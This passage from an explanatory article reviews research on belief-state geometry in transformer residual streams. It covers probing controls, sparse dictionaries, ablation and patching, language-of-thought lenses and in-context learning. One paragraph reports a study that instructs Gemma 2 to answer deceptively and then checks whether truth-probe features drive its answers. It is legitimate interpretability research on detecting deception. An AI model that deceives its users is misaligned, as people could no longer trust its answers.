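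Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a small example called the Zero-One-Random process. It writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and starts again. Its output might run 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1. The three hidden states are the three positions in the cycle:

- In Z, the source writes 0 and moves to O.
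- In O, it writes 1 and moves to R.
- In R, it writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves to Z.

Each token has a matrix. The entry in a given row and column is the probability that a source in the row's state will write that token and move to the column's state. With rows and columns in the order Z, O, R:

| From | Matrix for token 0 | Matrix for token 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
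| O | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| R | ½, 0, 0 | ½, 0, 0 |

The update after each token has two steps. First multiply the belief state, written as a row, by the matrix for the token that appeared. Then divide by the sum of the result, so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

new belief = (old belief × matrix for the token) ÷ (sum of the entries in that product)

The sum in the second step is also the probability that the predictor should have given that token.

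A reader who joins the stream at an unknown point starts with the belief (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) over states Z, O and R. Suppose the first token is 1. State Z never emits a 1, so it contributes nothing. State O always emits a 1 and moves to R, which contributes ⅓ to R. State R emits a 1 half the time and moves to Z, which contributes ⅙ to Z. The result is (⅙, 0, ⅓), and dividing by its sum, ½, gives the new belief (⅓, 0, ⅔).

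If the second token is 0, the ⅓ on Z moves to O, and half of the ⅔ on R moves to Z, because R emits 0 half the time. The resulting weights are (⅓, ⅓, 0), and dividing by their sum gives the belief (½, ½, 0). The third token then always identifies the state, since Z emits only 0 and O emits only 1. Any opening pair other than 10 identifies the state without a third token. After 01, for example, the source must be in R.

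### Why the next-token prediction is too little to remember

Three of these belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it:

| Text so far | Belief (Z, O, R) | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 10 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 1 |

A predictor that stores only its current prediction would store ½ after both 10 and 01. If the next token is 1, the sequences become 101 and 011. After 011, the random digit has just passed, so the next token is certain to be 0. After 101, the random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. The predictor must still make the same prediction in both cases, because it had the same stored value and received the same token. The two cases are equally common, so the best it can do is give 0 a probability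 of ¾ in both, and its average loss is then 0.31 bits higher than that of the ideal predictions.

Next-token training can therefore reward a model for retaining information about tokens beyond the next one. The loss at each position scores only the prediction of the next token, but the model will soon have to predict the later tokens too, and the retained information can help it do so.

According to *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* (Shalizi and Shalizi, 2014), a memory that contains everything in the past that helps to predict the next token also contains everything that helps to predict the entire future, provided that it can be updated from its current contents and the newest token alone. This is because the memory determines the probabilities for the next token, and each possible next token determines an updated memory, which gives the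 probabilities for the token after that. Repeating these steps gives the probability of any continuation.

The second condition matters a great deal for language models. It describes recurrent networks, which carry a single running state along the text. A transformer's attention can read the vectors at earlier positions, so the model could in principle recompute some things when it needs them. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication is much less obvious for transformers. They hypothesize that information about the whole future will be present somewhere among the layers at each position, and they test this on small trained models.

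### Prediction can need more memory than generation

In the Zero-One-Random process, the source needs only three states, because it always has a definite position in its cycle. A predictor that joins partway through needs seven belief states, three certain and four uncertain. It uses the uncertain states only during the opening tokens, before it knows the source's position in the cycle. For other sources, the predictor continues to need more states than the source, however many tokens it has seen.

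The theory behind this comparison is computational mechanics, which grew out of physicists' work on chaotic systems. It sorts all possible histories into groups called causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved three theorems about these states. Causal states predict the future as well as the full history does. No set of states that predicts equally well needs less memory. Any set that predicts as well with as little memory groups histories in the same way, except possibly those with zero probability.

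Memory here means the average number of bits needed to record which state is current. Two states take 1 bit if they are equally common and less if one is more common than the other. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that causal states are optimal for predicting futures of every length, which is the hardest prediction task. A predictor that only had to look a few tokens ahead might need less memory.

Generating text can be easier than predicting it. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) imagine a mouse trying to generate a path that a fox can't predict, and ask whether the mouse needs less memory than the fox. In one of their examples, each token in a stream of 0s and 1s differs from the one before with a probability of 0.45, so the stream is almost random. An ideal predictor must always remember the last token, which takes a full bit, even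 though that token barely changes the prediction.

A generator can produce exactly the same stream with less memory. After each token, it randomly chooses how to produce the next one. With a probability of 0.9, the next token will be a fresh coin flip, so the generator doesn't store the last token. Otherwise, it will repeat the last token. The generator therefore has three states ("flip", "write 0" and "write 1"), but it is in "flip" 90% of the time, so its memory averages only 0.57 bits. Ruebeck and colleagues found a two-state design that needs even less, 0.44 bits in this case. A predictor can't use either method, because the text doesn't reveal the generator's random choices.

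A source and its ideal predictor can differ even more in their number of states than in their amount of memory. Riechers and colleagues include a standard example called the Simple Nonunifilar Source, which usually has two hidden states, A and B. From A it always writes 1, then stays or moves to B with equal probability. From B it is equally likely to write 1 and stay or to write 0 and return to A. A 0 therefore shows that the source is in A. After that, the probability of another 0 is ¼ following one 1, ⅓ following two, ⅜ following three, and so on towards ½. Because the probability is slightly different for every run length, an exact predictor needs infinitely many states, even though the source has only two. An approximate predictor could merge all the long runs into one state with almost no loss of accuracy, because their predictions are nearly equal.

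These results give a precise meaning to one part of Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a source differs from being one. They are about memory, though, and don't show that prediction always takes more intelligence or computation. Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume that the source's statistics don't change over time and that the exact probabilities are available, and neither assumption holds for web text.

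### What the optimality argument leaves open

The mixture rule describes the best possible probabilities. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues write that a trained network can reach them only if some setting of its parameters produces them and training finds that setting. Real models meet both conditions only approximately. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues add that limited data and unfamiliar inputs also cause problems, but expect models to come closer to the ideal as they improve.

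Limited data is a problem even for a network of unlimited size. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) points out that the loss on a finite training set is lowest for a model that reproduces the frequencies in that set. Perfect memorisation is therefore best on the training text, while the mixture is best on new text from the same sources. Something about the network or the training process has to favour the general rule. A model can't memorise everything in a corpus of trillions of tokens when it passes over most of them only once or a few times, but the theorem doesn't establish what it learns instead.

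Rare sources have little influence on a model's average loss. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's main mix, so reducing the loss on every one of those tokens by a whole bit would lower the average by only 0.0004 bits. A model with limited capacity may lower its average loss more by using that capacity to predict ordinary web prose slightly better.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that this trade-off can produce a sharp threshold. They trained small models on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from the biographies when they made up a quarter of the mix or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, recall was still close to zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times in training. They explain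 the result as a packing problem in which each unit of capacity goes where it lowers the total loss most.

The experiment measured memory for facts and one arithmetic skill that behaved similarly. Recognising the format of a rare kind of log probably takes far less capacity than storing 320,000 biographies, so the threshold for it could be much lower. Still, the result shows that a model doesn't necessarily learn something just because learning it would lower the loss.

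The rule is also no help with text from a source outside the mix. Suppose that the two-source predictor from the first example receives Base64, with each character as a token. About 16% of Base64 characters are digits, which is too many for prose and far too few for the log. On average, though, each character is evidence for prose, and after a hundred characters the predictor gives prose a probability of nearly 1. It therefore keeps giving digits a probability of 0.02. A real model has been trained on many more sources and may combine them in ways that this toy predictor can't, but how it does so depends on the network rather than on the optimum. Xie and colleagues found a hint of this in small experiments, where larger models learned more accurately from examples in a prompt than smaller models with the same training loss.

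A model can make ideal predictions without storing a list of sources and a weight for each. The loss depends only on the combined probabilities, and many different sets of hidden states can generate the same text with the same probabilities. The theorems about causal states specify which histories a memory must distinguish, but not how a network encodes the distinction.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a model's predictions determine its last internal vector before the output. A language model compares this vector with one stored vector per token to get its probabilities. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors use all available dimensions, a linear transformation (a combination of rotating, stretching and shearing) turns one model's vectors into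 the other's.

The guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models that both give almost all the probability to the same answer, then rearrange one model's answer vectors. As these vectors grow longer, the difference between the two models' predictions shrinks towards zero, but no linear transformation relates their internal vectors. They also found large differences of this kind between normally trained image classifiers that performed about equally well. The construction relies on near-certain predictions, which are less typical of text, so it shows what is possible rather than what language models usually do. Their positive result covers only the final vector, not the layers where most of the computation happens.

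Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights a researcher chose by hand. It perfectly predicted a process that writes two random digits and then a third that shows whether the first two differ, but a linear probe could not read its belief states from its activity. A failed search with such a probe therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks the information it needs for ideal prediction.

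## How structure is read out of a trained network

To find out whether a network works out the correct sum, 62, before predicting the careless pupil's answer, researchers can look for that number in its internal activity. Finding it would show only that the information is present. Researchers would need separate tests to learn whether the network uses the number for its prediction and whether it can report the number when asked, since it might do the first without being able to do the second.

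### A probe, step by step

The usual test for whether a structure is present in a network is a linear probe. Shai and colleagues used one to look for belief states in a small transformer trained on an artificial source with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C.

1. They ran the transformer on every possible input sequence and recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream at each position.
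2. They labelled each recording with the ideal predictor's belief state after the same input, a list of three probabilities.
3. They used linear regression to find the weights that best turned the 64 numbers into the three probabilities.
4. They repeated the fit on only 20% of the recordings and scored it on the other 80%. The error was similar to that of the full fit.
5. They compared the result with controls. When they shuffled the labels among the inputs, the best the regression could do was to place every input at the centre, with equal probability on all three states. Recordings from earlier in training gave larger errors.

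Researchers often report a regression probe's score as R²:

R² = 1 − (probe's total squared error ÷ total squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The score can fall far below 0 on unfamiliar data. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) fitted a probe to count the distracting nouns in a sentence, and it scored −12.3 on sentences unlike those it was fitted on.

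A high R² means that a weighted sum of the network's activity recovers the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that the label may still account for very little of that activity.

Researchers also average the activity over all inputs that share a label and study how the averages are arranged. Shai and colleagues did this for the process whose third digit shows whether the two random digits before it differ, which has 36 belief states. Distances between belief states in the transformer closely matched the theoretical distances (R² = 0.95). Distances between next-token predictions matched them much less well (R² = 0.31), so the arrangement contained more than the next-token prediction. But averaging hides how much individual recordings overlap, and memory of recent tokens alone can arrange the averages in a ring.

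### What the controls rule out

A flexible probe can learn a task that the network never learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a nonsense task in which every word had a fixed, randomly chosen tag. A probe can learn the nonsense tags only by memorising words.

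| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural-network probe's 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe could memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary. This is the main reason to prefer simple probes, although they miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

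Shuffling the labels is a weaker control. It catches errors in the procedure and probes that fit noise, and most published probes pass it easily. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a three-way probe scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on 13 models, and fell to chance, about 0.33, after shuffling. But shuffling destroys any connection between the labels and the words of the text, so it can't show whether the probe relied on those words alone.

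A classifier that sees only word counts can. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports several controls for a probe that sorts descriptions into ten emotions:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on token vectors before the first layer | 54.5% |
| Weighted word counts, no language model | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

Word counts alone achieve most of the layer-11 probe's large improvement over chance, and the model's layers add only about nine percentage points. The same control matters for probes that identify authors, because word counts can sometimes match them.

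Researchers can use an untrained network to test what the architecture does on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses in a dead salmon that was shown photographs of people. The paper reports that when a language model with random weights processes 300 film-review sentences, a probe can still predict better than chance whether a review is positive. Random layers scramble the words without necessarily erasing them, so a probe can still detect words like "wonderful" or "dull". Researchers should credit training only with the improvement over the random network.

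Even a large improvement doesn't show which part of the training data produced the structure. To find out, researchers need a second model trained on different data. Ideally the two models would be otherwise identical, but most comparisons of published models fall well short of this.

### Sparse dictionaries

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

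activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

For any given input, nearly all the directions have a strength of zero. Researchers look at the texts that activate each direction and try to name what those texts have in common. Early dictionaries of these directions included some for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

A dictionary can reconstruct activity well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four standard dictionary designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A dictionary is therefore likely to miss a feature for a rare source, such as an unusual log format.

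Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on real language models while keeping parts of each dictionary random. These baselines scored nearly as well as ordinary dictionaries on the interpretability of their features (0.87 against 0.90), and about the same on targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). One of the three baselines was not fully random, because it let each direction move until its cosine similarity to its starting point fell to 0.8. Such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful feature, far above chance in 2,304 dimensions.

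In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. In many settings, dictionaries from untrained Pythia models scored about as well as those from trained ones. A named feature, though a good hypothesis, therefore needs further tests.

### Interventions

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change the network's activity and measure how the output changes. In ablation, they delete part of the activity. In patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activity from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output changes to match the first's.

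Sharma and colleagues used both on two-layer transformers that they had trained to predict nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a model has to track the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Probes could also read the depth of nesting, but deleting the directions the probes used had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from the current position to the matching opening bracket, however, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random attention link. Patching traced the critical step to the second layer's attention. Copying activity from an intact run into a corrupted one had no effect before that point and restored every answer after it.

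The models do seem to use the depth they record. Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the vectors that attention compares, and found that the same directions help determine which tokens the model attends to. Ablation can also miss a structure that the model uses because a second pathway takes over, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes as a common problem. A large effect is therefore good evidence that a model uses a structure, but a null result is weak evidence that it doesn't.

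Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They told it to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse dictionary to break a probe for truth into features. Of the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 2 were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the first two figures were closer, at 12% and 9%.

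### What a model can report

Asking a model what it has worked out is simple but can be less accurate than using a probe. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) labelled requests to a chatbot by whether the answer needs outside information, whether it needs calculation, and whether the request would change something in the world, such as a booking. In four models, linear probes got all three labels right for 92.5–94.8% of requests, compared with 83–86% for classifiers that used only the text and 54–69% for the models themselves when given the definitions and four examples.

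Some requests had misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contained the answer. On these requests, the probes fell to 58–62% and the text-only classifiers to 36–39%. The probes therefore used information beyond the surface wording, though they still depended on the wording.

The comparison with the models' own answers is uneven because each probe learned the labelling scheme from 1,600 examples, while the models were given four. In Meta's Llama 3.1, the gap was almost 19 points on whether a request needs outside information, where the boundary is a matter of definition, but only about 1 point on whether it changes the world. Part of the failure may therefore come from not understanding the categories rather than from not reporting what the model has worked out. Choo and colleagues say they did not test whether the models use the information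 when choosing tools.

### Which language a multilingual model works in

A model translating a French word into Turkish might go through English on the way. Wendler and colleagues argued in 2024 that Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English, does something like this. Their evidence came from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vector at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. English words for the concept often received a high probability in the middle layers, before words in the target language became more likely in later layers.

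Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested whether other methods give the same answer. They studied up to 12 models and 27 languages, and applied three methods to the same internal vectors:

- The logit lens shows which words the output step would produce from a middle layer.
- The tuned lens does the same after a learned correction for each layer, because middle layers may not use the format that the output step expects.
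- The activation-based method ignores words. For each language it records typical activity at each layer and fits a bell-shaped cloud to it, then calculates which cloud a new vector most probably belongs to.

When Llama 2 translated between languages other than English, the logit lens gave English words a fairly high probability across many of the model's layers. The effect was weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, which both had more multilingual training. This suggests that English in the training data contributes to the effect, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

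The methods' results differed more on ordinary exam questions in ten languages other than English. Bayazit and colleagues generated short continuations from a middle layer of the model and used a separate program to identify their language. The logit lens produced a lot of English, while the tuned lens and the activation-based method favoured the language of the question. This difference was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers. In Apertus, the activation-based method sometimes favoured a language that was neither English nor that of the question.

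Bayazit and colleagues also followed two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, through training. The logit lens and the activation-based method seldom gave the same top language at any stage. Neither changing the subject of the questions nor post-training made much difference.

Each method has a bias that could explain its result. The output step may turn a vector for a general concept into an English word because English words are the nearest to it. The tuned lens learns to predict the final layer, so it may show the output language at too early a layer. The activation-based method learns from text in each language, so traces of the input's script or vocabulary could bias its result towards the language of the question.

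None of the three shows which language the model uses. An intervention could test this, such as deleting the English component at a middle layer and checking whether French-to-Turkish translation gets worse. Bayazit and colleagues did not run such a test, but they cite patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues (2025) that partly separated a concept from the language of the answer. If that finding is correct, the middle layers may work with concepts that belong to no language, and the English words may come from the lens.

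### Same output, different structure

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines how different two networks can be inside when their outputs match. It studies tiny networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. Since the picture shows the output for every possible input, two networks that draw the same picture behave identically. Each internal neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture.

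Visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" images by choosing the ones they liked, evolved a network that drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to draw practically the same skull using gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the error. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons showed irregular patches, with no symmetry until the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained one it only distorted the picture. The difference remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of neurons and changed weights in random directions.

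The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce disorderly structure inside a network, perhaps in large language models too. The structure is fractured because the network handles one regularity with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

For language models, Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from behavioural tests of whether a skill learned in one setting works in another. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but answered 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed when asked to replace every other word in a sentence. These are small tests, and the second pair of tasks isn't quite equivalent, because grammar links the words in a sentence.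 GPT-4 passed the animal test, but Kumar and colleagues reply that wider training could have produced the right answers without unifying the mechanisms. That is possible, but it means that success on such a test can't count against their hypothesis.

The skull is also a poor analogy for a corpus. The network was trained to reproduce a single picture and was given every pixel, so learning the skull's symmetry offered no advantage. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest that training on very many skulls might produce a unified structure.

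Later work shows that gradient descent can do better even on single pictures. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues repeatedly removed near-duplicate neurons and retrained the rest. Symmetrical features emerged, but only at certain depths and with certain connections. They then changed the weights one at a time and had a vision model judge whether the picture was still recognisable. The picture remained recognisable for 5–28% of the weights, depending on the picture and training method, compared with none after standard pruning.

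In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull study, trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity and penalised the first for activity that was hard to compress. The penalised network used much more regular neurons to draw a butterfly. They also tried the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. With the penalty, the model typically learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth of the training steps.

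The transformer without this penalty fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. By then its neurons had gradually developed highly regular patterns, with only a standard penalty on large weights to encourage them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports a similar tendency in transformers trained on sources made of several independent parts. In one case, tracking each part separately takes only 10 dimensions, instead of the 242 needed to track every combination of parts.

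## Experiments with sources whose structure is known

Researchers who design the source can calculate the ideal predictor's belief state after every possible text, then look for it inside a network trained on text from that source. The first experiments used sources with a few hidden states and two or three tokens. Later experiments mixed several sources, hid one inside ordinary-looking English, or gave text from artificial sources to language models already trained on real text.

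### A source with endlessly many belief states

Shai and colleagues worked mainly with Mess3, the source with tokens A, B and C from the probing example. Each of its three hidden states has its own most likely letter. At each step, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two. It then writes the most likely letter for the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

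If the first letter is A, the ideal belief is 0.85 for state A and 0.075 for each of the others. If B follows, the belief becomes 0.36 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.05 for C. Reversing the two letters swaps the probabilities for A and B. No letter identifies the state with certainty, so the number of possible belief states keeps growing with the length of the text, from 3 after one letter to 9 after two and 6,561 after eight.

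A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each new letter moves every possible belief into a smaller, distorted copy of the triangle near one corner. The next letter does the same to that copy, so the points form a fractal of copies within copies. A network is unlikely to produce this pattern by accident.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 text. Using linear regression, they found a plane in its 64-dimensional residual stream where the recorded activations formed the fractal. The pattern became sharper as the loss fell.

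In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the same trained network used these directions, which the earlier work had not done. They changed the network's final activity to match a different belief and compared the resulting predictions with the correct ones for that belief.

| How they chose the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after an intervention |
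|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for the directions with the right effect | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression, the method Shai and colleagues had used, recovered the beliefs most accurately, but changing the network's activity along the directions it found barely changed the output. The regression had put most of its weight on directions in which the activity hardly varies. A probe can detect faint traces of the belief in those directions, but they have almost no effect on the prediction. Adding the penalty fixed this, and the resulting directions were fairly close to those from the direct search. So the network does use a plane that represents the belief, although the most accurate probe found a different one.

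Another limitation of Mess3 is that its belief state and next-letter probabilities determine each other exactly. A network that computed only the next-letter probabilities would therefore contain the same fractal. Intervening just before the output can't distinguish the belief state from those probabilities either.

In the process called RRXOR, two random digits are followed by a third that shows whether they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction, so it can test whether a network represents the belief states or only the predictions. Distances in the RRXOR network matched the belief states much better than the next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues couldn't find the beliefs in the last layer, but regression recovered them from all the layers together. That fits the theory, since the final step needs only the next-token probabilities and the network can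 discard everything else by then. Nobody has reported an intervention on the RRXOR network like the one on Mess3, so the evidence that it uses the extra information is weaker.

### How attention approximates the update

The exact belief update goes through the text one token at a time, multiplying and rescaling at each step. Attention instead processes all the earlier tokens at once and adds up what it takes from them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 gets round this. After attention, but before the feed-forward network, they found a fractal of a different shape. It closely matched this formula:

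approximate belief = belief with no text + sum over tokens of (belief given that token alone − belief with no text)

The formula adds a separate correction for each token, ignoring the other tokens. In one of the versions of Mess3 studied, the source stays in its current state 70% of the time and writes that state's most likely letter 60% of the time. After AB, the formula gives the three states probabilities of 0.35, 0.53 and 0.13, close to the exact values of 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. After AAAA, it gives state A a probability of 0.87, compared with an exact value of 0.81. The sum is too high because it counts each repeated A in full, although a fourth A adds little information to the first three.

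The feed-forward network then transforms this approximate pattern into something close to the exact fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues compared the shapes but did not derive this transformation mathematically. The formula fitted closely when each state produced its own letter between 20% and 60% of the time, and the fit gradually worsened outside that range.

Researchers could predict how much attention each token would receive. In this version of Mess3, a token's influence on the belief is multiplied by 0.55 at each step, and the attention weights shrank at the same rate. If a source usually leaves its current state, the influence also changes sign at each step, so an A is evidence against state A one step later and weak evidence for it two steps later. A single attention head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, one-head transformers did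 worse on such sources, and adding a second head with the opposite effect solved the problem.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found an even simpler method in a small transformer trained on a different source with three hidden states. The transformer's attention went almost entirely to a few recent tokens, and its output step was nearly identical to the best linear predictor based on the last eight. When older tokens stop affecting predictions this quickly, the source's belief state depends almost entirely on the last few tokens, so a probe could read accurate beliefs from a network that only keeps a window of recent text and never carries a belief forward.

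In a real document, one early line may show that everything after it is a server log. A network that relied on a short window of recent text would lose that information. Success on a source whose early text soon stops being useful for prediction therefore doesn't show that a model can keep track of information that stays useful.

### Two books and a copying mechanism

In many corpora, the source is fixed for a whole document, and its identity shows only in certain places. In Riechers and colleagues' Dursley and Wonka corpus, the two kinds of text are equally common and consist mostly of filler words, and the surname always follows "Mr.". An ideal predictor has a loss of 1 bit on the first surname in a document and none on later ones. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers that came close to this, predicting the first surname with low confidence and later ones with high confidence.

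The usual explanation for this ability is an induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021 and 2022. If "Mr." was followed by "Dursley" earlier in the text, the induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mr.". This normally requires two layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mr." came before. At a new "Mr.", the induction head in the second layer attends to positions with that record and copies the token there.

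An induction head gives the right answer without representing two books or a probability for each. It would also work for a name that never appeared in training, which a predictor restricted to the two known books could not handle. In the toy corpus, though, a model could reach the same loss by checking whether "Wonka" had appeared anywhere in the text. Riechers and colleagues inferred induction heads from a sudden drop in the training curve, which usually accompanies them.

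*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) offers an explanation for these sudden drops. In its corpus, every text follows its own random rules for which token comes next given the last few. A model can learn the rules of a new text only by counting what followed similar passages earlier in it. When the rules depended on the last three tokens, the loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus. The model first predicted from overall token frequencies, then from what had followed earlier occurrences of the latest token, then of the latest two, and finally of the latest three.

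They prove, for a simplified two-layer transformer and very long texts, that the training signal almost vanishes at each of these plateaus. A model that uses only the latest token, and uses it correctly, has to start using a second token to improve, but small changes in that direction make almost no difference at first. A network can therefore treat different sources alike for much of its training, even though separating them would lower its loss.

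### How fast uncertainty about a source can fall

Coin flips identify their source gradually, not at once as names do. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on flips of their biased coins, drawing one coin at random for each sequence. The transformers' losses at each position were close to the ideal predictor's, including the temporary rise in loss on a fair coin.

With only three different coins, the remaining uncertainty about the coin eventually falls exponentially. With a very large number, it falls much more slowly:

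average excess loss after n flips ≈ 1/(2n) nats, or about 0.72/n bits

The excess is about 0.02 bits per flip after 36 flips and 0.01 after 72.

The ½ comes from sampling error. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the squared error in an estimate of p after n flips averages about p(1 − p)/n. A small error raises the loss, in nats, by about its square divided by 2p(1 − p). Substituting the average squared error cancels p(1 − p) and leaves an average increase of about 1/(2n).

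This law applies to a source with a single unknown number. A writer has many habits, and a model could pick up some of them within a line but need pages for others. Riechers and colleagues point out that nested structure in text, such as brackets within brackets, can also produce this kind of slow decline. Finding such a curve in a real language model therefore wouldn't by itself show that the model was identifying its source.

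An ideal predictor of very many coins doesn't need a list of them. If their biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mixture rule reduces to a short formula:

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

A network could learn either this formula or the particular coins in its training data. The two give different predictions for a coin that was not in that data.

### Memorising sources or learning the family

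In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of these a transformer learns. Each source was a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and their weighted sum plus noise, and the model had to predict the sum for the newest eight numbers. They trained it to reduce squared error, which plays the same role for continuous numbers as log loss does for tokens.

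Two ideal predictors serve as standards. The first considers only the lists of weights used in training, and it has the lowest possible loss on the training sources. The second allows for any list of weights, but treats moderate weights as more probable than extreme ones.

With up to about 64 lists in training, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new lists. With more lists, it became more like the second predictor and did much better on new lists than the first would. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 lists, training on more examples of the same lists made the model more like the first predictor, while above the threshold it made the model more like the second. The threshold was higher for larger models.

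Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the training sources couldn't fully explain what the model had learned. The model did well on new sources because it had not reached the lowest possible loss on the training sources. This result is direct evidence against the simplest reading of the mixture rule, in which a trained network holds a weight for every source in its training data.

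Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) give a different interpretation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They call the two standards the memorising and generalising predictors, and find the same shift between them in three settings. In the simplest setting, each training text lists the colours of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns. With few urns, the model acts as if it had memorised them. With many, it predicts from the colour counts so far, adding a small constant to each count, as in the formula for coins. With an intermediate number, it generalises at first and memorises after more training.

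They explain this as a competition between fit and simplicity, and express the balance as log odds:

log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss saved by memorising) − (extra complexity of memorising)

N is the amount of training. Complexity depends on the compressed size of the predictor's program and data, so it rises with the number of urns the program has to list. Early in training, the second term dominates and the model generalises. The first term grows as training continues, and it eventually dominates if the list of sources isn't too long.

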